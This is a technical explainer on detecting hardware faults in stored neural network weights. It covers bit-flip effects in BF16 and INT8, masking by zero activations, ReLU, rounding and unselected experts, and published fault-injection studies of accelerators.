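# Detecting hidden faults in neural network weights when the outputs still match

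## What is a weight fault, and what can be compared to find one?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of stored numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and the hardware reads them from memory every time the network runs. If a weight changes afterwards, because a particle struck a memory cell or because a chip left the factory with a defect, the network may start to give wrong answers. It may also keep giving the same answers, since a weight has no effect while the value it multiplies is zero. The wrong weight then stays in memory and can affect the answer when another input makes that value nonzero.

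Engineers have long guarded against faulty hardware by running a computation twice and comparing the results. This can miss faults in a neural network's weights, because two copies of a network can agree on every output checked while their weights differ. Methods for finding these faults come from hardware testing, error-correcting codes and computer security, and they differ mainly in what they compare. Whether a method can find a given fault depends on how the network uses its weights, how the computer encodes them, and where in the machine the fault lies.

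### How a network uses its weights

A network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and passes another list to the next layer. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the calculation as a weighted sum of the inputs followed by a non-linear function. For output number j of a layer, the sum is

y_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i + b_j

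where x_i is the i-th input activation, w_ij is the weight that connects it to output j, and b_j is the bias, a constant that the layer adds whatever the input. The layer then applies an activation function to y_j. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so the next layer often receives many zeros.

Running a trained network is called inference. During inference the activations change with every input and the weights stay put. Suppose that one weight is wrong by a finite amount Δw_ij. The sum then moves by

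Δy_j = Δw_ij × x_i

The first factor depends on which bit changed and on how the computer encodes numbers. The second depends on the input.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Training usually produces weights as floating-point numbers, which many systems then convert to 8-bit integers (INT8) to save memory and energy. This conversion, called quantization, rounds each weight to a whole number of steps. In *Dependability analysis of neural networks implemented in Arduino*, Gracia-Morán, Ruiz and colleagues (2025) divide the range between the smallest and largest weights into 255 steps and store each weight as an integer q between −128 and 127. This integer represents a weight of scale × (q − zero), where "scale" is the size of a step and "zero" is the integer that stands for 0.0.

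Computers store such integers in two's complement, in which the eight bits have the place values −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping a bit adds or subtracts its place value. The worst flip moves the weight by 128 steps, about half the range, and the result still lies within the range of the healthy weights.

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two. A number has a sign bit s, an exponent e and a mantissa m. In formats with an 8-bit exponent, its value is normally (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m. FP32 uses 32 bits, 23 of them for the mantissa. BF16 keeps only the upper half of an FP32 number, which contains the sign, the whole exponent and 7 mantissa bits. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses only 5 for the exponent.

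*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a bit flip changes a BF16 weight w, depending on the bit's position. Flipping the sign bit turns w into −w, and flipping a mantissa bit changes w by at most half its size. Flipping exponent bit p, counted from zero, multiplies w by 2^(2^p) if the bit goes from 0 to 1, and divides it by the same factor if the bit goes from 1 to 0. For the top exponent bit, p = 7, the factor is 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38.

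The table shows these rules applied to a weight of 0.5. The INT8 example uses a weight range of −1 to 1, so 0.5 rounds to 64 steps, or 0.502.

| Format | Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | sign | −0.5 |
| BF16 | exponent, place value 128 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| BF16 | exponent, place value 64 | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| BF16 | exponent, place value 2 | 0.125 |
| BF16 | exponent, place value 1 | 1.0 |
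| BF16 | highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| BF16 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.504 |
| INT8 | place value −128 | −0.502 |
| INT8 | place value 64 | 0 |
| INT8 | place value 32 | 0.753 |
| INT8 | place value 1 | 0.510 |

Only one of the sixteen BF16 flips is catastrophic here, but the same bit is dangerous in almost every weight. Any BF16 number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit always raises the exponent. Most trained weights are that small. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of faults in embedded devices, they typically lie between −1 and 1. For magnitudes from 1 up to 2, the flip fills the exponent with ones, a pattern that floating-point formats reserve for infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation). Multiplying either by zero gives NaN, so a zero activation does not hide such a weight. The other exponent flips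 mostly shrink a small weight to nearly zero, which is like removing one connection and is much easier to overlook.

Experiments agree that flips in the high exponent bits do the most damage, though most of these experiments inject faults into a computation rather than into the stored weights. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) tested language models that compute in FP16. One of them, Phi, scored 62.79 on a question-answering benchmark when the top exponent bit flipped, and between 80.46 and 92.89 when other bits flipped. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into an input register during the training of a 60-million-parameter model. Flips in the two lowest exponent bits raised the model's loss, flips in the higher exponent bits led to NaN, and flips in the sign and mantissa made no noticeable difference. Li, Hari and colleagues,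 in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, also found that high exponent bits mattered most in image classifiers. In their tests, the number format affected the rate of wrong answers more than the choice of network did.

Gracia-Morán and colleagues flipped each bit of each stored weight in a tiny network that steers a robot from three proximity sensors. A single flip changed 2.6% of the outputs in INT8, 6.2% in FP32 and 10.2% in BF16. BF16 does worse than FP32 because it lacks the sixteen least significant bits, so a random flip is more likely to hit a bit that affects the output. But an FP32 weight also occupies twice as many memory cells in which a flip can happen, and once the researchers adjusted for that, FP32 was the most vulnerable format. Integer faults are not always mild. Of the outputs that changed because of a flip in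 a first-layer weight, 75% moved by more than 5% in INT8, compared with 13% in FP32.

There is also a formula for the average case. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, assume that every bit of every B-bit integer weight flips independently with probability p. For small p, the expected squared error in y_j, measured in integer steps, comes to roughly

p × (4^B − 1)/3 × Σ_i x_i²

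The top bit accounts for about three quarters of this. The independence assumption suits isolated particle strikes but fits badly for hardware where one broken wire corrupts a whole row of neighbouring bits. Bacellar and colleagues warn against reading their numbers as predictions for such hardware.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as a departure from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. In a neural network, a wrong stored weight is a fault, a wrong sum y_j is an error, and a wrong answer to the user is a failure. A fault does not always lead to an error, or an error to a failure. The paper calls a fault dormant while it produces no error, and an error latent while it is undetected. Here,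 a latent fault means one that is present but undetected, in particular a wrong weight that has not yet changed any of the outputs being compared.

Whether something is called a fault or a failure depends on the system being considered. For example, a wrong bit from a memory chip is a failure of the chip and a fault in the network that reads it.

Engineers call a wrong result that raises no alarm silent data corruption. Studies of neural networks often define it more narrowly. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues count silent data corruption in image classification only when the top-ranked label changes. Their figures therefore exclude faults that change all the scores but leave the same label on top.

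Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault occurs when a passing disturbance flips a bit without damaging the circuit. In a working register, the next value soon overwrites the error, but in the memory that holds the weights it can stay for months because inference never rewrites them. A permanent fault is damage to the hardware, which Ahmed and Tahoori (2024), in *Concurrent Self-testing of Neural Networks Using Uncertainty Fingerprint*, model in the usual way, as a cell stuck at one value. Writing the correct weight back repairs a transient flip but not a stuck cell. A stuck cell is harmless while the correct bit matches the stuck value, but loading a new version of the network can change the correct bit and make the stored weight wrong.

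An intermittent fault comes and goes with conditions such as temperature, voltage or the data in neighbouring cells. Avižienis and colleagues also use the word for transient physical faults. *Special Session* (Angione, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) reports that silent corruptions in data centres appear only under specific combinations of voltage, frequency, temperature and workload, so a test may have to run many times before it detects one.

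### How a stored weight goes wrong

Radiation, in the form of alpha particles and cosmic rays, is the classic cause of flipped bits in SRAM and DRAM, the standard on-chip and main memories. Ahmed and Tahoori consider permanent faults a minor concern in these memories but expect more of them in newer technologies such as resistive and phase-change memory, whose cells wear out after a limited number of writes. These newer memories can also lose stored data with age, and reading one cell can disturb others on the same line.

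Ageing can corrupt many bits at once. Ko and colleagues give the example of HBM3, a stacked memory that sits beside AI processors. One of its driver circuits typically serves 32 data bits per access and runs at a raised voltage, which adds to the risk of wear. If the circuit fails, all 32 bits can be wrong together. The chip's own error-correcting code, extra bits that let hardware find and repair a limited number of flips, cannot handle that many. Uncorrectable errors in HBM3 interrupted Meta's training of the largest Llama 3 model 72 times in 54 days, or once every 18 hours across 16,384 processors. That count excludes corruption that triggered no alarm.

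Some defects are present when a chip is made. Manufacturers test every chip, but Angione and colleagues estimate that in a device with a billion gates, a test covering 99% of possible faults still leaves about ten million uncovered.

Weights can also change during transfer. HBM3's built-in error-correcting code does not protect the data lines, the input and output circuits, or the vertical connections through the stack. Also, if a memory receives a wrong value and computes its check bits from it, those bits will match the wrong weight from then on.

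The remaining cause is deliberate interference by a person. Avižienis and colleagues mention heating a memory chip with a hairdryer to provoke errors that break software security. *The Weight of a Bit* used electromagnetic fault injection, which disturbs a chip from outside, and about 1.3% of the FP32 weights in each targeted block became NaN after a single injection. An attacker with more control can choose which bits to flip. *BitFlipScope* (2025), which tests ways of locating corrupted weights in language models, borrowed an attack method that selects weights by their size and by how sensitive the model is to them. A formula that assumes random flips is of little use for faults that someone has selected.

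### A wrong weight or a wrong multiplication

A multiplication can give the wrong product even when the weight is correct. In the Ethos-U55, the small commercial accelerator that Tyagi and colleagues studied, one unit moves weights from external memory onto the chip, a decoder reads them and sends them out, and an array of multipliers and adders does the arithmetic. The value in memory may be wrong, so every later read delivers the wrong number. Or memory may hold the right value while a copy in a register of the decoder or the array has a flipped bit. Or the weight may arrive intact at a multiplier that computes the wrong product.

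How to find and repair the fault depends on whether the stored weight is wrong or the hardware that uses it is broken. Reading the memory back and checking it bit by bit detects a wrong stored weight but misses a broken multiplier. Reloading the weights from a trusted copy corrects the stored values if the memory cells still work, but a broken multiplier will continue to corrupt calculations that use those weights. Such hardware defects can escape testing. Angione and colleagues simulated a multiplier and a larger floating-point unit, and two kinds of test left 28 timing faults undetected in the multiplier and 2,658 in the floating-point unit.

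Designers therefore protect the parts separately. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), an accelerator for satellites, has error-correcting codes on its memory interface, duplicate arithmetic circuits whose results it can compare, and three copies of its small controller.

### What can be compared

The final outputs are the easiest thing to compare. Two copies of the hardware run the same input, as in lockstep processors, and a checker looks for a mismatch. This tests a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the outputs for that input.

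Intermediate values show whether the computation was already wrong at a given layer, before later layers could hide the difference. They can be compared exactly with those from a second copy of the network that is known to be clean. *BitFlipScope* includes a setting with such a copy, where the aim is to trace the fault to a block of the network and then to a single parameter. Without a second copy, the values have to be checked against an expected range. Li and colleagues record the smallest and largest activations of each layer in fault-free runs, widen these limits by 10%, and flag any value outside them. The range check misses a wrong weight whose effects stay within the limits, and neither method reveals a wrong weight that was multiplied by zero.

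A check on the operations tests only whether the hardware correctly multiplied and added the numbers it received. The patent application *Fault Detectable And Tolerant Neural Network* describes circuits that carry checksums, extra sums that must agree with the results, through the fetching, multiplication and accumulation of a matrix. For the non-linear step, it duplicates the logic instead. If the hardware computes the checksum of the weights from the current matrix, the check misses a corrupted weight because the same wrong value enters both sides of the comparison. A checksum recorded when the weights were correct avoids this problem.

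Finally, one can compare the stored weights with a golden reference, a trusted record of what they should be, either bit by bit or through a short signature computed from them. This shows whether the memory still holds the same numbers. It needs no input, so zero activations cannot hide a changed weight. However, the comparison does not test the arithmetic, and it will not detect a weight that was already wrong when the reference was made.

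## Why can a wrong weight leave the output unchanged?

Suppose one weight in a layer, w_kj, becomes w_kj + δ, while the other weights and the inputs stay the same. In the sum for output j, the term w_kj·x_k becomes (w_kj + δ)·x_k, so the sum is off by δ·x_k. When x_k is zero, the error is zero, however large δ is. The layer's other outputs do not use w_kj, so they do not change.

For example, suppose a layer has three inputs and two neurons, where a neuron is one output and the weights that feed it. Neuron 1 has the weights (2, 3, −1), neuron 2 has (1, 4, 2), and both biases are zero. As an 8-bit integer, the weight 3 is 00000011. If bit 6, which has the place value 64, flips, the weight becomes 67.

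| Input | Correct outputs | Outputs with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 1) | (7, 6) | (7, 6) |
| (4, 1, 1) | (10, 10) | (74, 10) |

For the input (4, 0, 1), neuron 1 computes 2·4 + 3·0 − 1·1 = 7 with the correct weight and 2·4 + 67·0 − 1·1 = 7 with the wrong one, because both weights are multiplied by 0. No other input with 0 in second place can expose the error either. Hardware testers can avoid this problem by choosing the inputs themselves. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025), for example, describes test vectors that make each column of a multiplier array add up all its stored weights.

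The errors from two wrong weights can also cancel. If bit 6 also flips in the third weight of neuron 1, that weight changes from −1 to −65. For the input (4, 1, 1), the errors are then +64 and −64, so the neuron still outputs the correct value, 10. The input (4, 0, 1), which did not reveal the single fault, now gives −57 instead of 7. With several wrong weights, the error is Σ_i δ_i x_i, and the output stays the same whenever this sum is zero.

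A small activation shrinks the error from a wrong weight in proportion, but does not hide it completely. In *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators*, Salami, Unsal and Cristal (2018) injected faults into the registers of a simulated handwriting recogniser. In its input registers, 84.5% of the values were between 0 and 0.1, which limited the damage from faults in the weight registers. Faults in the registers that held the products did more harm, partly because those errors were not then multiplied by a small number.

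Large activations instead amplify the error from a wrong weight. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that random bit flips in OPT-125M, a small language model, barely changed its performance in most trials but ruined it in a few. The researchers traced representative failures to weights that multiply a single activation, channel 706. Its magnitude reaches about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stay within 0.2 of zero. The same change in a weight therefore produces an error at least 30 times larger there than in a typical neighbouring channel.

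### Faults that a zero does not hide

A zero hides a change to a weight only if δ is finite. If the weight has become infinite or NaN, its product with zero is NaN, and so is any sum that includes that product. If the weight 3 in the example had become NaN, neuron 1 would have returned NaN for both inputs.

Flipping the top exponent bit is enough to cause this in a weight with a magnitude from 1 up to 2. In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) identify such weights as a particular risk in the networks they studied, which label every pixel of an image for self-driving cars.

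NaNs are hard to overlook because they spread through later operations. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* adds that converting a NaN to an integer gives an undefined result, so designers of critical embedded systems usually try to rule NaNs out. But a NaN weight can still stay hidden if its input is zero and the software or hardware skips multiplications by zero. *Interface for Sparse Linear Algebra Operations* (2024) explains that a sparse matrix does not store its zeros, so they take no part in the arithmetic and create no NaNs.

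Software for language models has begun to skip zeros in this way. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes programs for graphics processors that list the nonzero activations in part of a layer and then load only the weights that go with them, so a NaN among the other weights never enters the calculation. The published algorithm lists only sums greater than zero. Any such comparison with NaN is false, so a sum that had become NaN would be left off the list and treated as zero. The same damaged model could therefore return NaN on one system and a normal answer on another.

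No activation multiplies a bias, so no single activation can hide a wrong one, and the error shifts the sum for every input. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of biases in the final layer. If the bias was negative, the network never chose the corresponding class again, and if it was positive, the network always chose it. After they shrank the networks and converted them to integers, only the biases remained sensitive.

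Faults in a quantized layer's scale or zero-point also tend to change the output, because all of the layer's weights share these parameters. Bacellar and colleagues show that a wrong scale multiplies the whole sum by the wrong factor. A zero-point that is off by ΔZ shifts the output by −scale × ΔZ × Σ_i x_i. If the inputs come from ReLU, none is negative, so this shift disappears only when every input is zero. Such faults are rare because the two parameters take up little memory. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, an 8-bit zero-point and a 32-bit scale, about 5 in a million random bit flips would hit either parameter.

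Activations can also have a zero-point, which creates a less obvious exception. Suppose the computer stores the activation 0.0 as a nonzero integer z. The layer needs Σ_i w_i (q_i − z), where q_i is the stored activation, and it can compute this as Σ_i w_i q_i − z Σ_i w_i. The second term does not depend on the input, so software can compute it in advance. If a weight later changes by δ, the precomputed term no longer matches the weights, and an activation of 0.0 leaves an error of δ·z. The fault is hidden when the multiplier receives a stored value of 0, which may not represent an activation of 0.0.

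### Where the zeros come from

ReLU is the largest source of zeros in many networks. If positive and negative sums were equally common, about half of its outputs would be zero. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastic activations* that the share is significantly higher in practice. During training, some neurons also become "dead", meaning their sums are negative for all inputs. ReLU then gives them a gradient of zero, so training stops adjusting their weights. A weight that multiplies a dead neuron's output can take any finite value without changing the network's output.

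Other zeros come from the data. Photographs have black regions, and the images of handwritten digits that Salami and colleagues used are mostly blank background. A weight attached to a corner pixel may receive only zeros across a whole test set. Image networks also commonly add a border of zeros, called padding, around a picture so that a layer's output has the same width and height as its input.

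Integer formats also create zeros by rounding any activation within half a step of zero. If activations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an 8-bit format with steps of 1/32 covers the range from −4 to just under 4 and turns about 1.2% of them into zeros. A 4-bit format that covers nearly the same range needs steps of 1/2 and turns about 20% into zeros. Converting a network to lower precision can therefore hide faults that were visible before.

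Many language models have few exact zeros because they use smoother functions than ReLU. One is SiLU, defined as x/(1 + e^(−x)). According to Lomeli and colleagues, most leading language models have adopted a design based on it. Apart from rounding, SiLU is exactly zero only when its input is zero. It gives −0.27 for an input of −1 and −0.00045 for an input of −10. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) makes the same point about SiLU in LLaMA and about GELU, a similar function, in Falcon.

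Developers chose these functions for a small gain in accuracy, and some researchers doubt that the gain matters much. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) trained three versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch, using ReLU, SiLU and GELU. They performed about equally well, but ReLU produced far more zero activations. Cetin and colleagues trained with ReLU and a penalty on the size of activations. More than 99% of the activations they targeted became zero, with little effect on performance. If developers return to ReLU to save computing time, they will also make weight faults easier to miss.

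One zero can hide many weights in such a model. Modern language models contain feed-forward blocks, which Cetin and colleagues describe as holding over two-thirds of the parameters in larger models. For an input x, the block computes

y = (ReLU(x W_g) ⊙ (x W_u)) W_d

where W_g, W_u and W_d are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If entry n of ReLU(x W_g) is zero, it cancels entry n of x W_u, so a finite error anywhere in column n of W_u disappears even though the inputs to that column were not zero. Row n of W_d then receives a zero and is hidden too. A fault in column n of W_g stays hidden only while the sum it feeds remains negative.

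SiLU's small activations hide a wrong weight less reliably than exact zeros do. *ReLU² Wins* found that setting a LLaMA model's smaller activations to zero barely affected performance until about 70% of them were zeroed. A moderate error in a weight that multiplies only such small activations would therefore probably be hard to notice in the model's answers. But flipping a weight's top exponent bit can change the weight so much that the error is still large after multiplication by a small activation.

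### Weights that the network uses many times

In a fully connected layer, each weight multiplies one activation per input. A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, reuses its weights by sliding a small grid of them, called a kernel, across the image and computing a sum at every position. The layer's input usually has several channels, which are grids of activations that each represent a different feature of the image. At position p, a kernel weight with offset u in channel c multiplies the activation x_c(p + u), so changing the weight by δ changes the output at p by δ·x_c(p + u).

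The fault is therefore hidden only if x_c(p + u) is zero at every position. If each activation in a 14 × 14 channel has a 90% chance of being zero, a fault in a fully connected weight that multiplies one of them has a 90% chance of staying hidden. For a fault in a kernel weight that multiplies all 196, the chance is 0.9^196, or about one in a billion, if the zeros are independent.

Zero activations in real networks are not independent, and a channel can be dead, meaning it is zero everywhere for every input. Errors in the kernel weights that multiply a dead channel don't affect the output. Padding can have the same effect on a very small image. If a 3 × 3 kernel passes over a single activation bordered by zeros, the central weight multiplies the activation and the other eight multiply only padding.

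Language models also apply the same weight matrices to every token, the piece of text the model processes at one position. A wrong weight that leaves the output unchanged for one token may change it for the next. Cetin and colleagues found that the maximum number of nonzero activations for any token was often orders of magnitude above the average, so an unusual token may expose faults in many weights that ordinary text leaves idle.

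*High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Kundu, Soyyiğit and colleagues, 2020) models a grid of multipliers like the one in Google's TPU, with a stuck bit in one weight register. The fault has no effect on a layer that is too small to use that part of the grid, or on one whose weight already matches the stuck bit. But the same register holds a different weight for each layer, so a fault that is harmless in one layer can cause an error in the next. Using an exhaustive model checker on a 4 × 4 grid, Kundu and colleagues found that the probability of a wrong output rose steadily as the number of layers increased from one to five.

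### Errors that disappear after the multiplication

Even when δ·x_k is not zero, later steps can remove the error. ReLU removes it if the correct and faulty sums are both negative. For example, ReLU outputs 0 whether the sum is −50 or −20. If the correct sum is positive, ReLU passes on a positive error in full but limits a negative one. If the correct sum is 20 and the faulty sum is −1,000, the output drops only from 20 to 0. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) found that ReLU can neutralize a weight that a bit flip has made hugely negative, and that the flips that ruined a network were those that greatly increased a weight.

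Max pooling, which many image networks use to shrink their activations, keeps only the largest value in each small window. If a window contains 3, 9, 4 and 1, an error that turns the 4 into an 8 leaves the result at 9, while one that turns it into a 12 changes the result to 12.

Rounding removes errors that are small compared with the sum. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator*, simulated a chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers, adds the products in a 32-bit register, and then scales the total back to 8 bits by dividing by a power of two. Suppose the divisor is 128 and the correct total is 1,000. The chip computes 1,000/128 = 7.8 and stores 8. If a weight is too large by 64 and its activation is 1, the result is 1,064/128 = 8.3, and the chip still stores 8. If the activation is 2, the result is 8.8, and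 the chip stores 9. Floating-point formats lose small errors too. Near 256, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2 apart, so an error of 0.5 often vanishes when the computer stores the sum.

Jonckers and colleagues ran 10 million passes and flipped one register bit in each. A flip in a weight register affected the output only if the error remained after both scaling and ReLU, and the errors that reached the output were mostly small. Flips in the last register, which comes after both steps, always reached the output. Errors in activations were also more likely to reach the output than errors in weights, because the chip sends each activation to several columns of multipliers, and an error can pass through ReLU if just one of those columns has a positive sum.

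Saturation hides errors at the ends of a function's range. If an 8-bit output cannot exceed 127, a wrong weight that changes the scaled sum from 150 to 170 still gives 127. The sigmoid functions of older networks flatten out in a similar way, and researchers once hoped that this would make neural networks naturally immune to faults. Piuri tested this idea mathematically in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (*Journal of Parallel and Distributed Computing*, 2001).

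Piuri calculated a neuron's output from its sum s with the function f(s) = (1 − e^(−s))/(1 + e^(−s)), which levels off at −1 and 1. For a neuron near the top of this range, Piuri set a maximum acceptable output error μ and found the sum at which the output has fallen to 1 − μ. If μ is 0.01, that sum is about 5.3. An error can therefore lower a correct sum of 10 by about 4.7 before the output changes by more than 0.01. The output still changes slightly, so a comparison of exact values could detect the fault. A step function, which outputs only −1 or 1, hides the error completely as long as the sum keeps its sign.

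In Piuri's simulations of small classifiers, a wrong value on one connection had very little effect, while a fault that corrupted a whole neuron's output often caused serious classification errors. Retraining the network with the fault in place removed most, but not all, of the effect of a wrong connection. Piuri concluded that designers cannot rely on neural networks to be fault-tolerant by themselves. Training neurons to stay in the flat part of their activation curve would help, but this training takes longer, needs more precise weights, and cannot guarantee that every error stays within bounds.

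Saturation also fails to mask NaNs. In the image-labelling networks of Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, flipping the top exponent bit of a parameter produced NaN if its magnitude was between 1 and 2. With ReLU, only 8% of the parameters were in that range, but the flips mislabelled 35% of the pixels on average. With a sigmoid, 14% of the parameters were in that range, and the flips mislabelled 18% of the pixels. The sigmoid limited the damage from most of the huge finite values, so nearly all the remaining damage came from NaNs.

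An error that gets through one layer may still shrink in the next. Bacellar and colleagues use a simplified model in which each layer multiplies the error by the same factor λ. After ten layers, an error shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size if λ is 0.5, and grows 58-fold if λ is 1.5. In an integer network, an error that keeps shrinking eventually rounds to zero.

An error can also disappear at the last step, when a classifier computes a score for each class and reports only the class with the highest score. Suppose the two neurons in the earlier example are the final layer. For the input (5, 1, 1), the correct scores are 12 and 11, and the fault changes them to 76 and 11. The first class still has the higher score, so the fault shows up in the scores but not in the label. For the input (1, 1, 1), the fault changes the scores from 4 and 7 to 68 and 7, which changes the label.

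To count faults, researchers have to decide which of these changes matter. Li and colleagues tried four definitions: a different top label, a correct label that drops out of the top five, and a change of more than 10% or more than 20% in the top label's confidence score. The definitions gave similar counts for networks that choose among 1,000 classes, because an error that changed the top label usually also pushed that label out of the top five and changed its score a lot. A network that labels every pixel produces many labels at once, so an error has more chances to change one of them. If a language model always picks the highest-scoring token, small errors can leave its output unchanged, as they can with a classifier. But it picks a new token at each step, and one different token changes the input for everything that follows.

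### Experts that do not run

Some networks leave out large parts of themselves for each input. In a mixture-of-experts model, certain layers contain several alternative sets of weights, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, and the model runs only those with the highest scores. The layer's output is

y = Σ_e g_e(x) E_e(x)

where E_e(x) is the result from expert e and g_e(x) is the importance that the router gives it. For an expert that the router does not select, g_e(x) is zero. This has the same effect as a zero activation, except that it hides every weight in the expert at once. If a layer has 64 experts and runs 8 for each token, 87.5% of its expert weights have no influence on that token. Even a NaN does no harm there, because the model never computes the expert's result.

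A fault in an expert can affect the output as soon as one token uses that expert. But the router selects experts based on the content of the text, so a test that covers only one kind of text may never use some of them. If each token instead had an independent 1-in-8 chance of using the faulty expert, at least one of the first 100 tokens would almost certainly use it.

Other designs also read only a small part of their memory for each input. Lomeli and colleagues mention product-key memory, a large store from which a network retrieves a few entries at a time. Bacellar and colleagues study networks built from lookup tables instead of weights. Each table uses K binary inputs to select one of 2^K stored bits, so with six inputs, a wrong bit affects one input pattern out of 64.

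Faults in the router's weights aren't hidden this way, because the model uses those weights for every token. A fault there can change which experts run, including whether a damaged expert runs.

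## How often do weight faults stay hidden, and what happens when they surface?

Researchers measure masking by fault injection. They change a bit on purpose, run the network, and compare the result with a fault-free run. Published masking rates range from about a quarter of faults to more than 99%. Much of this spread comes from where the experimenters put the faults and what they counted as an effect.

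Many of these experiments do not test faults in stored weights. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of language models, injects errors only into the arithmetic. It assumes that memory always delivers correct data because error-correcting codes can handle memory faults. Tyagi and colleagues make the same assumption about the memories of the Ethos-U55.

Tests at the chip maker NVIDIA partly support this. Saxena (2021), in *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, describes object-detection systems run in a neutron beam, with a total exposure equal to 2,000 years of natural neutron radiation. The systems produced silent data corruptions when error-correcting codes were switched off in both main and on-chip memory, but none when the codes were on in both. Saxena adds that these codes do not detect every permanent fault. They also use extra power and slow the system, and Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025),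 in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, note that this can be too much for cheap embedded devices.

### Flips in the on-chip copy of a weight

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) ran an early large experiment that included weights, described in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. They simulated Eyeriss, an accelerator in which each small arithmetic unit has its own weight buffer, with 16-bit fixed-point numbers. They tested four image classifiers. ConvNet sorts pictures into 10 classes, and the other three sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000. For each network and buffer type, they injected 3,000 random bit flips, one per run, and counted how often the top label changed.

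| Network | Weight buffer | Shared buffer between layers | Input register | Partial-sum register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 66.37% | 69.70% | 70.90% | 27.98% |
| AlexNet | 3.17% | 0.16% | 0.00% | 0.06% |
| CaffeNet | 2.87% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| NiN | 4.13% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A flipped weight bit left the label unchanged in 96% to 97% of runs in the three ImageNet networks, but in only about a third of runs in ConvNet. Li and colleagues attribute ConvNet's sensitivity mainly to its small number of layers. It also lacks the normalization layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet, which shrink an error by averaging the wrong value with correct neighbours.

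The ImageNet networks were much more sensitive to flips in the weight buffer than in the other buffers. A convolutional layer reuses each weight across the image, whereas a wrong value in the input register affects only one row and a wrong partial sum affects only the next addition.

The weight buffers also hold many bits that a particle could hit. Engineers express failure rates in FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. For NiN, Li and colleagues estimate 3.9 FIT for the weight buffers and 0.004 FIT for all the registers in the arithmetic circuits. For ConvNet, the weight buffers alone reach 62.74 FIT, above the limit of 10 FIT that the safety standard for road vehicles suggests for the whole chip.

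These figures describe a flip in a temporary copy of a weight. The study excluded main memory, and a flip in an on-chip buffer disappears when the accelerator next loads that buffer. A wrong weight in main memory is loaded again each time, so it can affect every new image. The 96% to 97% is therefore the chance that a fault stays hidden for one image, and is little help in estimating how long a lasting fault would go unnoticed.

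### Weights with a stuck bit

Ruospo and colleagues studied permanent faults in weights. In software, they forced one bit of one FP32 weight to stay at 0 or 1, ran a fixed set of images, and compared each result with the fault-free one. They then removed the fault and introduced the next. They tested a version of LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, on 37 images, and Tiny YOLO, which finds objects in photographs, on seven. They introduced between about 7,100 and 9,600 faults in each layer.

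A fault counted as masked if nothing in the result changed. For LeNet, a fault was safe if the top label's confidence score moved by less than 5%, and unsafe if the score moved further or the label changed. For Tiny YOLO, a fault was unsafe if it changed the number of objects found or their labels, or if it moved the top-ranked object's location by more than 5%. Faults in the sign and mantissa were all masked or safe, so every unsafe fault was in an exponent bit.

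Rates from this kind of experiment include many faults that change nothing. The fault list has a "stuck at 0" entry and a "stuck at 1" entry for each bit, and one of the two always matches the bit already in memory. Half the entries therefore leave the weight correct, and no input could expose them. The exponent takes up 8 of the 32 bits, so only about one entry in eight changes a weight's exponent, and the unsafe share cannot be much higher than that.

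In LeNet, the unsafe share was about 50% higher in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones. Li and colleagues had found the opposite for flips in arithmetic registers. Ruospo and colleagues suggest that a stuck weight in an early convolutional layer damages all the feature extraction that follows. Convolutional layers also reuse each kernel weight in many operations, which probably contributes to the difference, since a flip in an arithmetic register spoils only one operation in either kind of layer.

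Giving each layer a similar number of faults makes the layers easy to compare, but particle strikes would not be spread evenly across them. One fully connected layer holds 98% of this LeNet's weights. If every memory cell is equally likely to fail, about 98% of the faults will be in that layer, and the whole network's rate will be close to that layer's.

Saxena's slides also report on permanent weight faults in an object-detection network, far fewer of which stayed hidden. They give three shares, 34.2%, 39.37% and 26.43%, and three outcomes: silent data corruption, "inclusion" (which the slides do not define) and masked. If the two lists are in the same order, only about a quarter of the faults were masked. Faults in the input data changed the result in less than 1.8% of cases.

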